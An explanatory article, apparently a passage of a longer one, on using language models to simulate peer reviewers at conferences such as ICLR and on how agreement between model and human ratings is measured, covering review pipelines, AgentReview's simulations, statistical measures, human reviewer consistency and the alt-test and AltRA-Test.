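# Using language models as stand-ins for human reviewers: simulated reviews, agreement with real reviewers and the risk of leakage

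## Peer review and how a language model is made to stand in for a reviewer

In peer review, researchers read each other's unpublished papers and advise an editor or conference committee on whether to accept them. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the biggest of which now receive tens of thousands of submissions a year, and each submission needs several reviewers. A simulated review is one that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes in place of one of those reviewers. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models began to produce credible complete reviews from full manuscripts around 2023. Earlier programs did smaller jobs, such as predicting from an abstract whether a paper would be accepted.

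### What a review contains and how it leads to a decision

Most of the evidence on simulated reviews comes from one venue, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, describe the form that its reviewers filled in for 2024 and 2025. Reviewers wrote a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. They gave separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution; a quality judged separately like this is called an *aspect*. They also scored their confidence in the review and gave the paper an overall rating, which could only be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A 5 is usually read as just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 as just above it, so the one-point step between them changes the recommendation from reject to accept.

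In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR tells reviewers to answer four questions before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. Reviewers then give their recommendation with one or two key reasons.

Three to five people review each paper, most often four. The authors reply in a *rebuttal*, and reviewers may then change their ratings. An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the discussion and may call a meeting about borderline cases. No formula converts ratings into a decision. The lowest average rating among accepted papers is 2.5 and the highest among rejected papers is 7.0, according to *ICLR 2026 statistics*, compiled from public records by Paper Copilot, a site that tracks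 conference data.

Ratings also change during the discussion, mostly upwards. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 23% of ratings and lowered about 1%, which moved the average from 4.78 to 5.15. Ratings of the same paper also became closer to one another, by 9–10% on average. Some of this may come from good rebuttals and some from reviewers conforming to one another, but the two cannot be separated using these data. Because the final rating reflects the discussion as well as the paper, a model that has read only the paper lacks some of the information behind the rating.

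### Why ICLR supplies most of the data

ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read submissions, reviews, author replies and decisions. This includes the papers that ICLR rejected, which are needed to test whether a model recognises a weak paper. This is still the case in the current cycle. Under ICLR's author guidelines for 2027, anonymous reviews became public on 29 October 2026, decisions are due on 9 December, and rejected and withdrawn papers stay on the site.

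OpenReview displays only the final version of each review, so anyone who downloads the ratings later gets the post-discussion ones. Kargaran and colleagues could study how the ratings changed only because they had saved a copy of the reviews when they first came out.

Ratings from different years are not directly comparable either. For 2026, ICLR changed the scale to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In November 2025, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed. ICLR (2026) explains in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* that it reset every score to its pre-rebuttal state, froze the discussion and reassigned the area chairs. ICLR's timeline of the incident dates the reset to 28 November, a day after the conference learned of the flaw. Paper Copilot lists an average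 rating of 5.12 for 2025 and 4.21 for 2026, across 19,814 submissions. This drop does not show that the papers got worse, because the old scores of 1, 3 and 5 had become 0, 2 and 4, and the 2026 ratings had probably also missed the usual rise during discussion.

### Three jobs for a simulated review

To *replace* a reviewer, a model must produce ratings that would lead area chairs to decisions at least as good as before. Even a model that ranks papers correctly will fail if it rates them all two points too high, unless somebody corrects the ratings.

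Using a language model to *add an opinion* requires less of the model. The AAAI-26 conference did this when it supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. People still make the decisions, and a review that finds a real error is useful even if its rating is inaccurate.

The remaining use of a simulated reviewer is as *data in a study of reviewing*. A researcher may want to know how one lazy reviewer affects decisions, which is hard to test at a real conference. For this use, the simulated reviewer has to respond to the change roughly as a person would, but it doesn't have to be right about any particular paper.

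Researchers who build these systems tend to oppose using them to replace people in peer review. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who simulate a whole conference in *AGENTREVIEW*, strongly advise against replacing human reviewers with models. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) combine model and human judgements to predict ratings, but they call automating acceptance with their predictor a misuse.

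### From PDF to rating

The study by Tan and colleagues is a convenient one for following the production of a simulated review, because they print their prompts. They used 3,408 papers, 1,417 from ICLR 2019 and 1,991 from ICLR 2021, and three models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. (GPT-4.1 read only 1,995 of the papers, for reasons of cost.)

1. *Paper text.* A program converts the PDF to plain text, removes author names, affiliations and giveaway words such as "accepted", and cuts the text off at 100,000 characters. Plain text carries no images, so the model judges the figures from their captions and from whatever the authors wrote about them.
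2. *Form and instructions.* The model gets the text along with a role (a careful assistant that judges only from the paper), a list of aspects with definitions, and a scoring guide. It also gets a cutoff year and an instruction to use no later references, so that it does not mark down a 2019 paper for ignoring work from 2022. An instruction cannot remove what a model has already learned, of course.
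3. *Critique and aspect scores.* For each aspect the model writes up to 200 words grounded in the paper, and gives a score.
4. *Rating.* The model gives an overall score from 1 to 10, with verbal anchors (1 is "trivial or wrong", 6 is marginally above the acceptance threshold), and a recommendation to accept or reject. Everything comes back in a fixed format that a program can read.

Even the layout of such a form may matter. The instructions list the aspects before the overall score, but the answer template puts the overall score at the top. Language models write from beginning to end, so a model that does no reasoning before it answers would commit to a score before writing the reasons for it.

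When all of this happens in one request, the method is called a *single prompt*. It is cheap and easy to repeat. According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, its known faults are feedback that is too positive and too generic, and reviews that ignore the required format. Much of the later work aims to fix those faults.

*Multi-stage systems* divide reviewing into smaller tasks. DeepReview checks novelty, then reviews the paper along several dimensions, then checks the reliability of its output. In MARG, a leading model assigns parts of the work to other models that specialise in experiments, clarity or impact. Giving a model one narrow task is meant to produce specific comments, but these systems need many more model calls, and an early mistake can spread to more places.

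Other systems use *agents with assigned traits*. An agent here is a model that plays one role across several steps, and a trait is a short description in its prompt saying that the reviewer is, for example, an expert, careless or hostile. These systems are usually meant for studying the review process rather than producing better reviews.

Another approach uses *models trained on past reviews*. OpenReviewer is a fairly small model, Llama-8B, trained further on 79,000 expert reviews. This teaches it the tone, format and severity of real reviewers, and presumably their bad habits. Some groups add reinforcement learning, in which a model produces reviews and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Remor's reward is based on criticism, relevance and suggestions that authors can act on, but a review can score well on all three without being correct.

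The categories overlap. ReviewMT, for example, trains models on past reviews and then has them act out a dialogue between reviewer, author and decision maker.

### The ten-aspect scheme

Written reviews are hard to compare with one another, so Tan and colleagues split the review into ten aspects. They present these as a finer version of the four criteria that NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, gave its reviewers for 2026.

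| Aspect | NeurIPS 2026 criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and Evidence Rigor | Quality | Whether proofs are right and evidence backs each claim |
| Experimental Design and Robustness | Quality | Whether tests are sound and results hold up under changed conditions |
| Reproducibility and Transparency | Quality | Whether others could repeat the main results |
| Limitations | Quality | Whether the paper is open about assumptions and failures |
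| Clarity and Writing | Clarity | Organisation, definitions, notation |
| Significance and Impact | Significance | Importance of the problem and likely influence |
| Future Work Potential | Significance | Whether the paper opens up further research |
| Originality and Novelty | Originality | What is new compared with earlier work |
| Related Work and Positioning | Originality | Whether the paper places itself fairly among others |
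| Ethics and Societal Impact | Separate Broader Impact statement | Possible harms, approvals and safeguards |

For each aspect, the model returns a score from 0 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive), a free-text rationale and a *reason code*, which it picks from a fixed list of reasons, typically eight. The codes make it possible to count how often two reviewers give the same reason, but the model can give only one code per aspect, even when two apply. For example, two codes would apply under Experimental Design if a paper had thorough ablation studies (tests that remove one component at a time) but no comparison with the obvious competing method.

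Three letters keep the quantities apart:

- **A**, the AI signal, is the set of aspect scores and reason codes that the model gives after reading the paper.
- **H**, the human signal, is the matching set for a human reviewer. ICLR reviewers never filled in ten aspects, so a second model call reads each human review, without the paper, and fills in the fields on the reviewer's behalf. It records whether the reviewer discussed the aspect at all and, if so, a score and a code.
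- **Y**, the target, is the number that the study tries to predict: the average overall rating from the paper's human reviewers.

Suppose a paper proposes a training schedule in which each layer of a neural network warms up at its own pace. For the aspect Originality and Novelty, the model reads the paper and gives a score of 0.75, along with the code for a well-reasoned combination of existing techniques and a few sentences on why nobody had combined the two ideas before. The score and code go into A. The rationale is for people to read, and Tan and colleagues do not use it for prediction.

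The second model call scores the human reviews for novelty. One reviewer describes the schedule as a small tweak to a familiar method, and the model records "discussed", 0.25, and the code for minor modifications only. Another complains that missing citations make the novelty impossible to judge, and the model records "discussed", 0.25, and the code for missing citations. The third writes only about the experiments, and in this case the model is instructed to record "not discussed" and a neutral 0.50. The average human score for novelty is therefore 0.33, although both reviews that discussed novelty were scored 0.25. If the overall ratings were 4, 5 and 6, then Y is 5.

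So reviewers who don't discuss an aspect pull H towards the middle. The "discussed" field lets a predictor allow for this, but a plain comparison of scores would show the model 0.42 above the humans when the gap from reviewers who did discuss the aspect was 0.50. Reviewers rarely discuss some aspects at all. For example, only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews in this dataset discuss ethics, depending on the extraction run.

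H is also a model's reading of what a person wrote, so both sides of a comparison between A and H depend on a model, and an extraction error looks just like a disagreement about the paper. Taking H from the same reviews whose ratings make up Y also risks leakage, because the text may reveal the rating. Tan and colleagues describe their results as a retrospective proxy and "likely optimistic".

### AgentReview and what a simulation can establish

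Jin and colleagues built AgentReview with GPT-4 in 2024, and it remains the standard example of using simulated reviews as study data. They used 523 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023, 350 of which were rejected. Every simulated participant was the same model with a different prompt.

The simulation has five phases. Three reviewers each read the paper alone, write a review and rate the paper from 1 to 10. Simulated authors write rebuttals. The area chair opens a discussion and the reviewers update their reviews. The area chair then writes a summary and finally accepts three or four papers from each batch of ten, to match ICLR's average acceptance rate of 32%.

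In the baseline simulation, no participant has a particular character. Jin and colleagues then gave a reviewer a trait (responsible or irresponsible, benign or malicious, knowledgeable or not) or gave the area chair a style, reran the affected parts, and compared the decisions with the baseline. Simulation suits this kind of comparison because the experimenter can change one description while keeping the papers and most of the other reviews the same. It also allows tests that a real conference could not run, such as making a third of the reviewers malicious.

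The best-known result is that reviewers' biases produced a 37.1% variation in decisions. It comes from the malicious setting, which agreed with the baseline on 62.91% of papers. That sounds dramatic, and it is a real result about the simulator. But the rest of the same comparison complicates it:

| Trait given to a reviewer | Decisions that differ from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Benign | 13.4% |
| Responsible | 27.2% |
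| Unknowledgeable | 30.2% |
| Irresponsible | 31.0% |
| Knowledgeable | 32.1% |
| Malicious | 37.1% |

A knowledgeable reviewer changed slightly more decisions than an ignorant one, and a responsible reviewer changed more than a quarter of them. Near-ties are a likelier explanation for this than bias. The simulated reviewers gave most papers a rating between 5 and 5.25, but the area chair still had to accept about a third of the papers. When papers are almost tied, any disturbance will change which ones are accepted. For comparison, two area chairs who each accepted 32% of papers at random would differ on about 44%. Malice did have an effect, but much of the 37.1% may be due to this instability.

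The figure also can't be applied directly to human reviewers. Jin and colleagues say in their limitations that they did not compare the simulated outcomes with actual review results. A rough comparison is still possible. In the baseline simulation, discussion cut the spread of ratings by 27.2%. Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement fell by 9–10% at the real ICLR in 2024 and 2025. The measures and years differ, but the simulation seems to have got the direction of the change right and overstated its size.

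There is better evidence that rebuttals affect the outcome. When Jin and colleagues removed the rebuttal and discussion phases, 13.9% of decisions changed, which they call surprisingly minimal. But because the acceptance rate was fixed, a little over a fifth of the accepted papers lost their places to others. Kargaran and colleagues found a similar share, with nearly 20% of papers in the real top 30% dropping out of it after rebuttals, though they call this effect substantial.

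Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, later rebuilt the AgentReview pipeline on the model DeepSeek-R1 to study how simulated reviewers treat papers written by other models. They first tested it against real decisions on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, half accepted and half rejected. It matched the real decision 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ones (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The sample made the task easier than real reviewing, because the rejected papers had official scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9, which left out the contested papers in between, where rebuttals change most ratings.

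That check supports the claim that such a system can often tell a strong paper from a weak one, but it doesn't support the 37.1% figure, which is a claim about how a panel behaves when one member turns hostile. Supporting that figure would require comparing real panels with and without such a member and finding a shift of about the same size in their decisions.

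## How agreement between AI and human assessments is measured

Li and colleagues reported how often their simulated panel matched the real decisions and how strongly its scores correlated with the human ones. Neither figure shows whether the panel was too generous, how far its scores typically were from the human scores, or whether one more human reviewer would have come any closer. A model can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. Interpreting any measure also requires knowing how well human reviewers agree with one another, and they don't agree very well.

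### Six measures

In the formulas below, aᵢ is the model's rating of paper i, hᵢᵣ is human reviewer r's rating of that paper, and Yᵢ is the average of its human ratings (the target Y from the previous section). N is the number of papers. The formulas also apply to ratings of a single aspect, such as soundness.

The *signed difference* shows whether a model is lenient or severe:

Δᵢ = aᵢ − Yᵢ

A positive average over all papers means leniency. But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that overrates half of the papers by three points and underrates the other half by three has an average signed difference of zero. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) avoids this by dropping the sign first:

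MAE = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

This is the typical distance, in rating points, between the model's rating and the human average. For the model just described, it would be 3.

*Rank correlation* shows whether the model puts the papers in the same order as the reviewers, whatever numbers it uses. For Spearman's version, rank the papers once by the model's ratings and once by the human averages, and call the gap between a paper's two ranks dᵢ:

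ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

A Spearman's ρ of 1 means that the two sets of ratings put the papers in the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The formula assumes no ties, but ties are common because reviewers have only a few ratings to choose from. When ties occur, researchers give tied papers the average of their ranks and compute an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Adding two points to every rating leaves ρ unchanged.

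*Cohen's kappa* suits categories such as accept and reject. Raw agreement is a poor guide when one category dominates: two reviewers who each reject 90% of papers at random will agree on 82% of them. Kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each accepts. A value of zero means they agree no more often than chance would predict. For ordered ratings, a weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

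Kappa can mislead when nearly all the scores are the same. Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, which compared models with human assessors on 141 literature reviews by graduate students. Both humans and models gave scores close to their own averages, so the researchers reported the share of scores within one point of each other as well as weighted kappa.

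The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) splits the variation in scores into a part that comes from differences between papers and a part that comes from differences between raters of the same paper:

ICC(1,1) = V(between papers) / [V(between papers) + V(within papers)]

The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) shows how well one rater's scores could stand in for another's. Unlike rank correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently harsher. A second version, ICC(1,k), measures the reliability of the average of k raters' scores and divides the within-paper variation by k. It is always higher than the single-rater ICC when there is any agreement (a single-rater ICC of 0.30 becomes 0.63 for an average of four), so it matters which version a study reports.

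*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares a model's scores with the conference's decisions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(accepted scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC needs no acceptance threshold, so a model that rates every paper too low for acceptance can still get a perfect value if it ranks every accepted paper above every rejected one. Ties between accepted and rejected papers lower it, though. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked models to rate each paper from 1 to 4 and to estimate its percentile among all submissions. On decided ICLR 2026 papers, one model had an AUC of 0.49 with its ratings and 0.66 with its percentiles, probably because it rates almost every paper a 2.

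### Two models and five papers

In a hypothetical example, human reviewers give five papers average ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the conference accepts the last two. Model X rates the papers 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. Model Y gives every paper a 5.

| Measure | Question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed difference | Is the model lenient or severe? | +1.5 | 0 |
| MAE | How far is a typical rating from the human average? | 1.5 | 1.2 |
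| Rank correlation | Are the papers in the same order? | 1 | None (all tied) |
| Cohen's kappa | Do the verdicts match more often than by chance? | 0.62 | 0 |
| ICC(1,1) | Could one set of scores stand in for the other? | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| AUC | Do accepted papers score higher than rejected ones? | 1 | 0.5 |

(For kappa, a rating of 6 or more counts as an accept. For the ICC, the two raters are the model and the human average.)

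Y wins on both measures of distance, although anyone could produce its ratings without opening the papers. X's error is also much easier to fix, because subtracting 1.5 from every rating makes X perfect. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, use a general form of this correction. It stretches and shifts a model's ratings until they have the same average and spread as the human ones:

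a′ = s·a + b, where s = σ(Y) / σ(a) and b = mean(Y) − s·mean(a)

For X, s is 1 and b is −1.5. Y cannot be corrected, because its ratings have no spread and σ(a) is therefore zero. Qin and colleagues fitted the correction on the same papers they analysed, which is fine for a diagnosis. A conference would have to fit it on earlier papers, and it might no longer hold for new ones, since Guo found that a new version of a model can give far harsher ratings than the old one.

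Dividing the distance by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 gives a *closeness score*, which looks more like a grade:

closeness = 1 − |a − Y| / (highest rating − lowest rating)

With papers rated from 1 to 10, X has an average agreement score of 0.83 and Y has 0.87. These scores are less impressive than they look because human averages rarely lie near the ends of the scale, which makes it hard to get a bad score. A model that gave all five papers a 10 would still get 0.44.

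The bigger problem is that closeness favors models that give scores near the middle. A model that gives every paper the same score has the smallest average distance from the human scores when it chooses their median, and it does better the more tightly those scores cluster. If the five human averages were 4.5, 4.75, 5, 5.25 and 5.5, Y would get 0.97 without distinguishing between the papers, while a model that ranked them perfectly but rated each one 1.5 points too high would still get 0.83. Counting scores within one point of each other has the same flaw. In the original example, Y is within a point on three papers out of five and X on none.

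A model that gives every paper the same score can look accurate, especially on individual aspects. Tan and colleagues record a neutral 0.50 when an aspect isn't discussed, so a model that always answered 0.50 would look almost perfect on ethics, which reviews seldom discuss. Reporting how a constant answer would have scored on the same papers is a simple safeguard.

A prompt can bring a model's ratings close to human ratings on average without improving how well it ranks papers. Qin and colleagues tested ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. One prompt gave the model past score patterns and told it to lower its first rating, usually by about a point. Of the ten prompts, it had the smallest mean signed difference from human ratings (0.05) but also the lowest rank correlation with them (0.32). The prompt with the highest rank correlation (0.42) produced ratings that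 were 1.33 points too high on average.

### How well human reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.34, meaning that only about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. The average ICC may be an overestimate, because larger studies tended to report lower agreement. It fell to 0.23 in an analysis that gave those studies more weight.

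NeurIPS has twice tested reviewer agreement directly by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as programme chairs, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43, for a raw agreement of 74%. Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have agreed on 61%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.33.

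The 2021 experiment was larger. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, where random decisions would have produced 35.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Without them the figure is 26.6%. Agreement was lowest on the top papers. One committee picked 29 for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common.

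Duplicate committees require a lot of extra reviewing, so researchers also use ordinary review records to estimate the noise. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees from ICLR data. With three reviewers per committee, its estimate for 2021 matches the NeurIPS estimate.

The ICLR figures vary a lot from year to year. Qin and colleagues report ICC(1,k) values between 0.60 and 0.73 across research areas at ICLR 2024. For ICLR 2025, Guo cites Jiang and Ng's correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers. For ICLR 2027, Guo reports a much lower Spearman correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the mean of the other two, across 36,464 submissions with three public reviews.

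These figures compare different things, but they can be roughly converted to the correlation between two individual reviewers. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation r, and R is the correlation between the average scores of two groups of k reviewers, then r = R / [k − (k − 1)R]. The table assumes three reviewers per committee at NeurIPS and four at ICLR 2024.

| Setting | Reported agreement | Approximate agreement between two single reviewers |
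|---|---|---|
| Journals (Bornmann and colleagues) | ICC 0.34 | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.55 between committee averages | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | 0.575 between committee averages, before discussion | 0.31 |
| ICLR 2024 (Qin and colleagues) | ICC(1,k) 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| ICLR 2025 (Jiang and Ng) | 0.41 between two reviewers | 0.41 |
| ICLR 2027 (Guo) | 0.20 between one reviewer and the mean of two | 0.15 |

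The low figure for 2027 could have causes other than worse reviewing. Guo collected the ratings a day after ICLR released them, before any discussion, whereas the public records for earlier years normally hold the post-discussion ratings. ICLR 2027 also used a scale with only four ratings, and 57.5% of the initial ratings were a 2. So many ties leave few differences in rank to correlate.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated agreement by fitting a statistical model to about 6,000 scores. The model treats each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After adjusting for leniency, half of the variation in scores is therefore opinion that other reviewers don't share, and two reviewers' scores should have a correlation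 of 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they found between the committees. But that figure compares average scores, and if single reviewers had a correlation of 0.50, averages of three should reach about 0.75.

One possible explanation is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it, which would make them agree more than two reviewers who had not spoken. Discussion did bring reviewers of the same paper closer together at ICLR. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, however, it hardly brought separate committees closer to each other, as the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Reviewers therefore seem to be conforming to one another more than converging on the quality of the paper. In 24 cases, both NeurIPS committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

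No one type of reviewer obviously accounts for the disagreement either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement was related to factors including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and most of the effects were small.

Reviewers could also agree with one another and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They also found no significant correlation (0.05) between review scores and citations for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, though they did find one for rejected papers. A model that agrees closely with human reviewers may therefore be good at recognising weak papers but no better than they are at spotting important ones.

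### Comparing a model with a reviewer fairly

A model's ratings can correlate more strongly with the average of several reviewers than two reviewers' ratings do with each other, without the model agreeing with reviewers better than a human does. Averaging cancels out some of the individual opinion in the ratings, so an average is easier to predict than a single rating. Suppose that any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.30 with each other, and a model has a correlation of 0.41 with the average of three reviewers. A fourth human reviewer would also have a correlation of 0.41 with that average.

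The opposite mistake is to compare a reviewer with an average that includes the reviewer's own rating. This gives the reviewer an advantage over a model, whose rating is not part of the average. With three reviewers at the same level of agreement, a reviewer's correlation is 0.37 with the average of the other two but 0.73 with the average of all three.

One solution is to compare individual ratings throughout. Qin and colleagues take the average distance between the model and each reviewer, and set it beside the average distance between all pairs of reviewers:

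D(AI–human) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) Σᵣ |aᵢ − hᵢᵣ|

D(human–human) = (1/N) Σᵢ [2 / (mᵢ(mᵢ − 1))] Σ |hᵢᵣ − hᵢₛ|, summing over each pair of reviewers r and s once

Here mᵢ is the number of people who reviewed paper i. If three reviewers gave a paper 4, 5 and 6 and the model gave it a 5, the model's distance from the average is 0. But the model's score differs from the three reviewers' scores by 1, 0 and 1, so D(AI–human) for this paper is 0.67. The three human pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2, so D(human–human) is 1.33.

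The choice of measure substantially affects the results. With the most basic of the ten prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an MAE of 1.58 against the human average, while pairs of human reviewers differed by 1.40 on average. The model therefore seems only 13% further from the reviewers than they are from one another. The true gap is 31%, because D(AI–human) was 1.83.

The pairwise comparison still has the weakness seen with model Y. Let V be the variance of reviewers' ratings and r the correlation between two reviewers. The average squared distance is 2V(1 − r) between two reviewers and V between a reviewer and a model that always gives the overall mean. The constant model is therefore closer to the reviewers than they are to one another whenever r is below 0.5, as in every row of the table above. At r = 0.30, the average squared distance between two reviewers is 40% larger than that between a reviewer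 and the constant model. A D(AI–human) below D(human–human) is therefore not evidence that a model can tell good papers from bad ones.

Guo's *matched design* solves this by comparing rankings. For each paper with three reviews:

1. Pick one of the human reviewers at random.
2. Take the mean of the other two ratings as the reference.
3. Across all the papers, compute the rank correlation between the chosen reviewers and the reference.
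4. Compute the rank correlation between the model and the same reference, on the same papers.
5. Repeat with new random picks, and look at the difference between the two correlations.

The human and the model now both predict what two other people thought, and neither contributes to the reference. In Guo's largest comparison involving a Claude model, which used 99 ICLR 2027 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.44 and a single human scored 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to +0.42, so even 99 papers leave a lot of uncertainty.

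The way Guo sampled papers is one of two design details that could skew the result. Guo chose equal numbers of papers from several bands of human ratings, which overrepresents very weak and very strong papers and can make ranking easier. On a smaller sample of 24 papers, the single human's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when Guo weighted the bands by their real sizes.

The rating scale can also affect measured agreement. The models gave percentiles from 0 to 100, while the humans chose from four ratings, so the models had fewer ties. Guo therefore grouped the percentiles into four levels with the same distribution as the human ratings. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage stayed about the same, at 0.22.

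The model keeps one small advantage that the design can't remove. It rates every paper with the same severity, while the "single human" is a different person from paper to paper, and some are harsher than others. Based on Cortes and Lawrence's variance estimates, these differences in harshness account for about 9% of the variation in human scores.

### Testing whether a model may replace a reviewer

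None of these measures comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one for annotation in general, where an annotator is anyone who labels or rates items. Their *alternative annotator test*, or alt-test, leaves out one human at a time and checks whether the model represents the remaining humans at least as well as the person left out. For ratings, it works like this:

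1. Leave out annotator j. For each item, compute the root mean squared distance between the model's rating and the ratings of the remaining annotators, and do the same for j's rating.
2. Count the share of items on which the model is at least as close as j, and the share on which j is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than j's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
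4. Repeat for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if the expert does better on most items. With ε at 0.2, no ties and enough items, a model that comes closer than the expert on only 41% of items would pass. Passing therefore means that the model is an acceptable trade-off, which is a weaker claim than being as good as an expert.

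Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, summaries and images of skin lesions, and at least one model passed on nine of them. None of the datasets contained peer reviews. Results could also differ from one aspect to another. On the lesion images, all the tested models passed on colour but did poorly on shape. A test of simulated reviews would also need a separate result for each aspect.

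The alt-test is hard to apply to a conference because it requires the same people to rate the same papers. It needs at least three annotators who each rate 30 or more items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. At NeurIPS in 2014, 1,474 reviewers produced about 6,000 scores, or roughly four each. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to combine annotators from separate groups into one artificial annotator, but call this less than ideal, and reaching 30 scores at NeurIPS would mean combining about eight reviewers. A better solution is a special study in which three qualified reviewers all read the same 50 to 100 papers, which would require 150 to 300 expert reviews for one research area.

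Calderon and colleagues prove that, with this distance measure, the ideal model predicts the mean of the human ratings for each item. But when reviewers agree as little as they do in peer review, a model that gives every paper the overall mean rating will also tend to beat the reviewers, for the reason given above. Converting ratings to ranks, a variant that Calderon and colleagues offer, doesn't fix this problem if tied papers all get the middle rank.

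Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data. When human annotators judged whether summaries were consistent with the source text, they gave the top score 89% of the time. The model Mistral-v3 gave similarly lopsided scores and passed the test for that aspect, although its correlation with the humans across the whole dataset was only 0.12. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the humans agree, and to use a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low.

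*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the need for shared annotators. The test requires at least three human ratings per item, from any annotators, and about 100 items are often enough. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and measures how much agreement falls. Agreement is usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For panels of three, the model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%, with 95% confidence.

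There is some evidence that the test identifies the right models. One of the 20 datasets, a set of small photographs, has known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate on it as the average human, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. None of these datasets covered peer review either.

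Alpha's correction for chance makes it harder for model Y to pass. Including a constant rating in a panel of three roughly halves alpha. If human reviewers have an alpha of 0.30, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.23, and Y would fail because it would lower alpha to about 0.15. But the test allows a larger drop as human agreement falls. At a human alpha of 0.15, the mixed panel only has to stay above 0.065, and Y would leave it at 0.075, so Y would pass with enough papers. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random similarly began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

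The initial ICLR 2027 ratings, at roughly 0.15, appear to fall below that level. The ICLR 2024 ratings probably reach it, but they were recorded after a discussion that the model has not seen.

Passing the alt-test or AltRA-Test would also be the wrong goal for a simulation meant as data in a study of reviewing. Both tests reward a model that predicts the average rating, which makes a panel more consistent than real panels are. For such studies, Omar and colleagues provide a stricter version, which a model fails if it changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction.

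## Agreement on overall ratings

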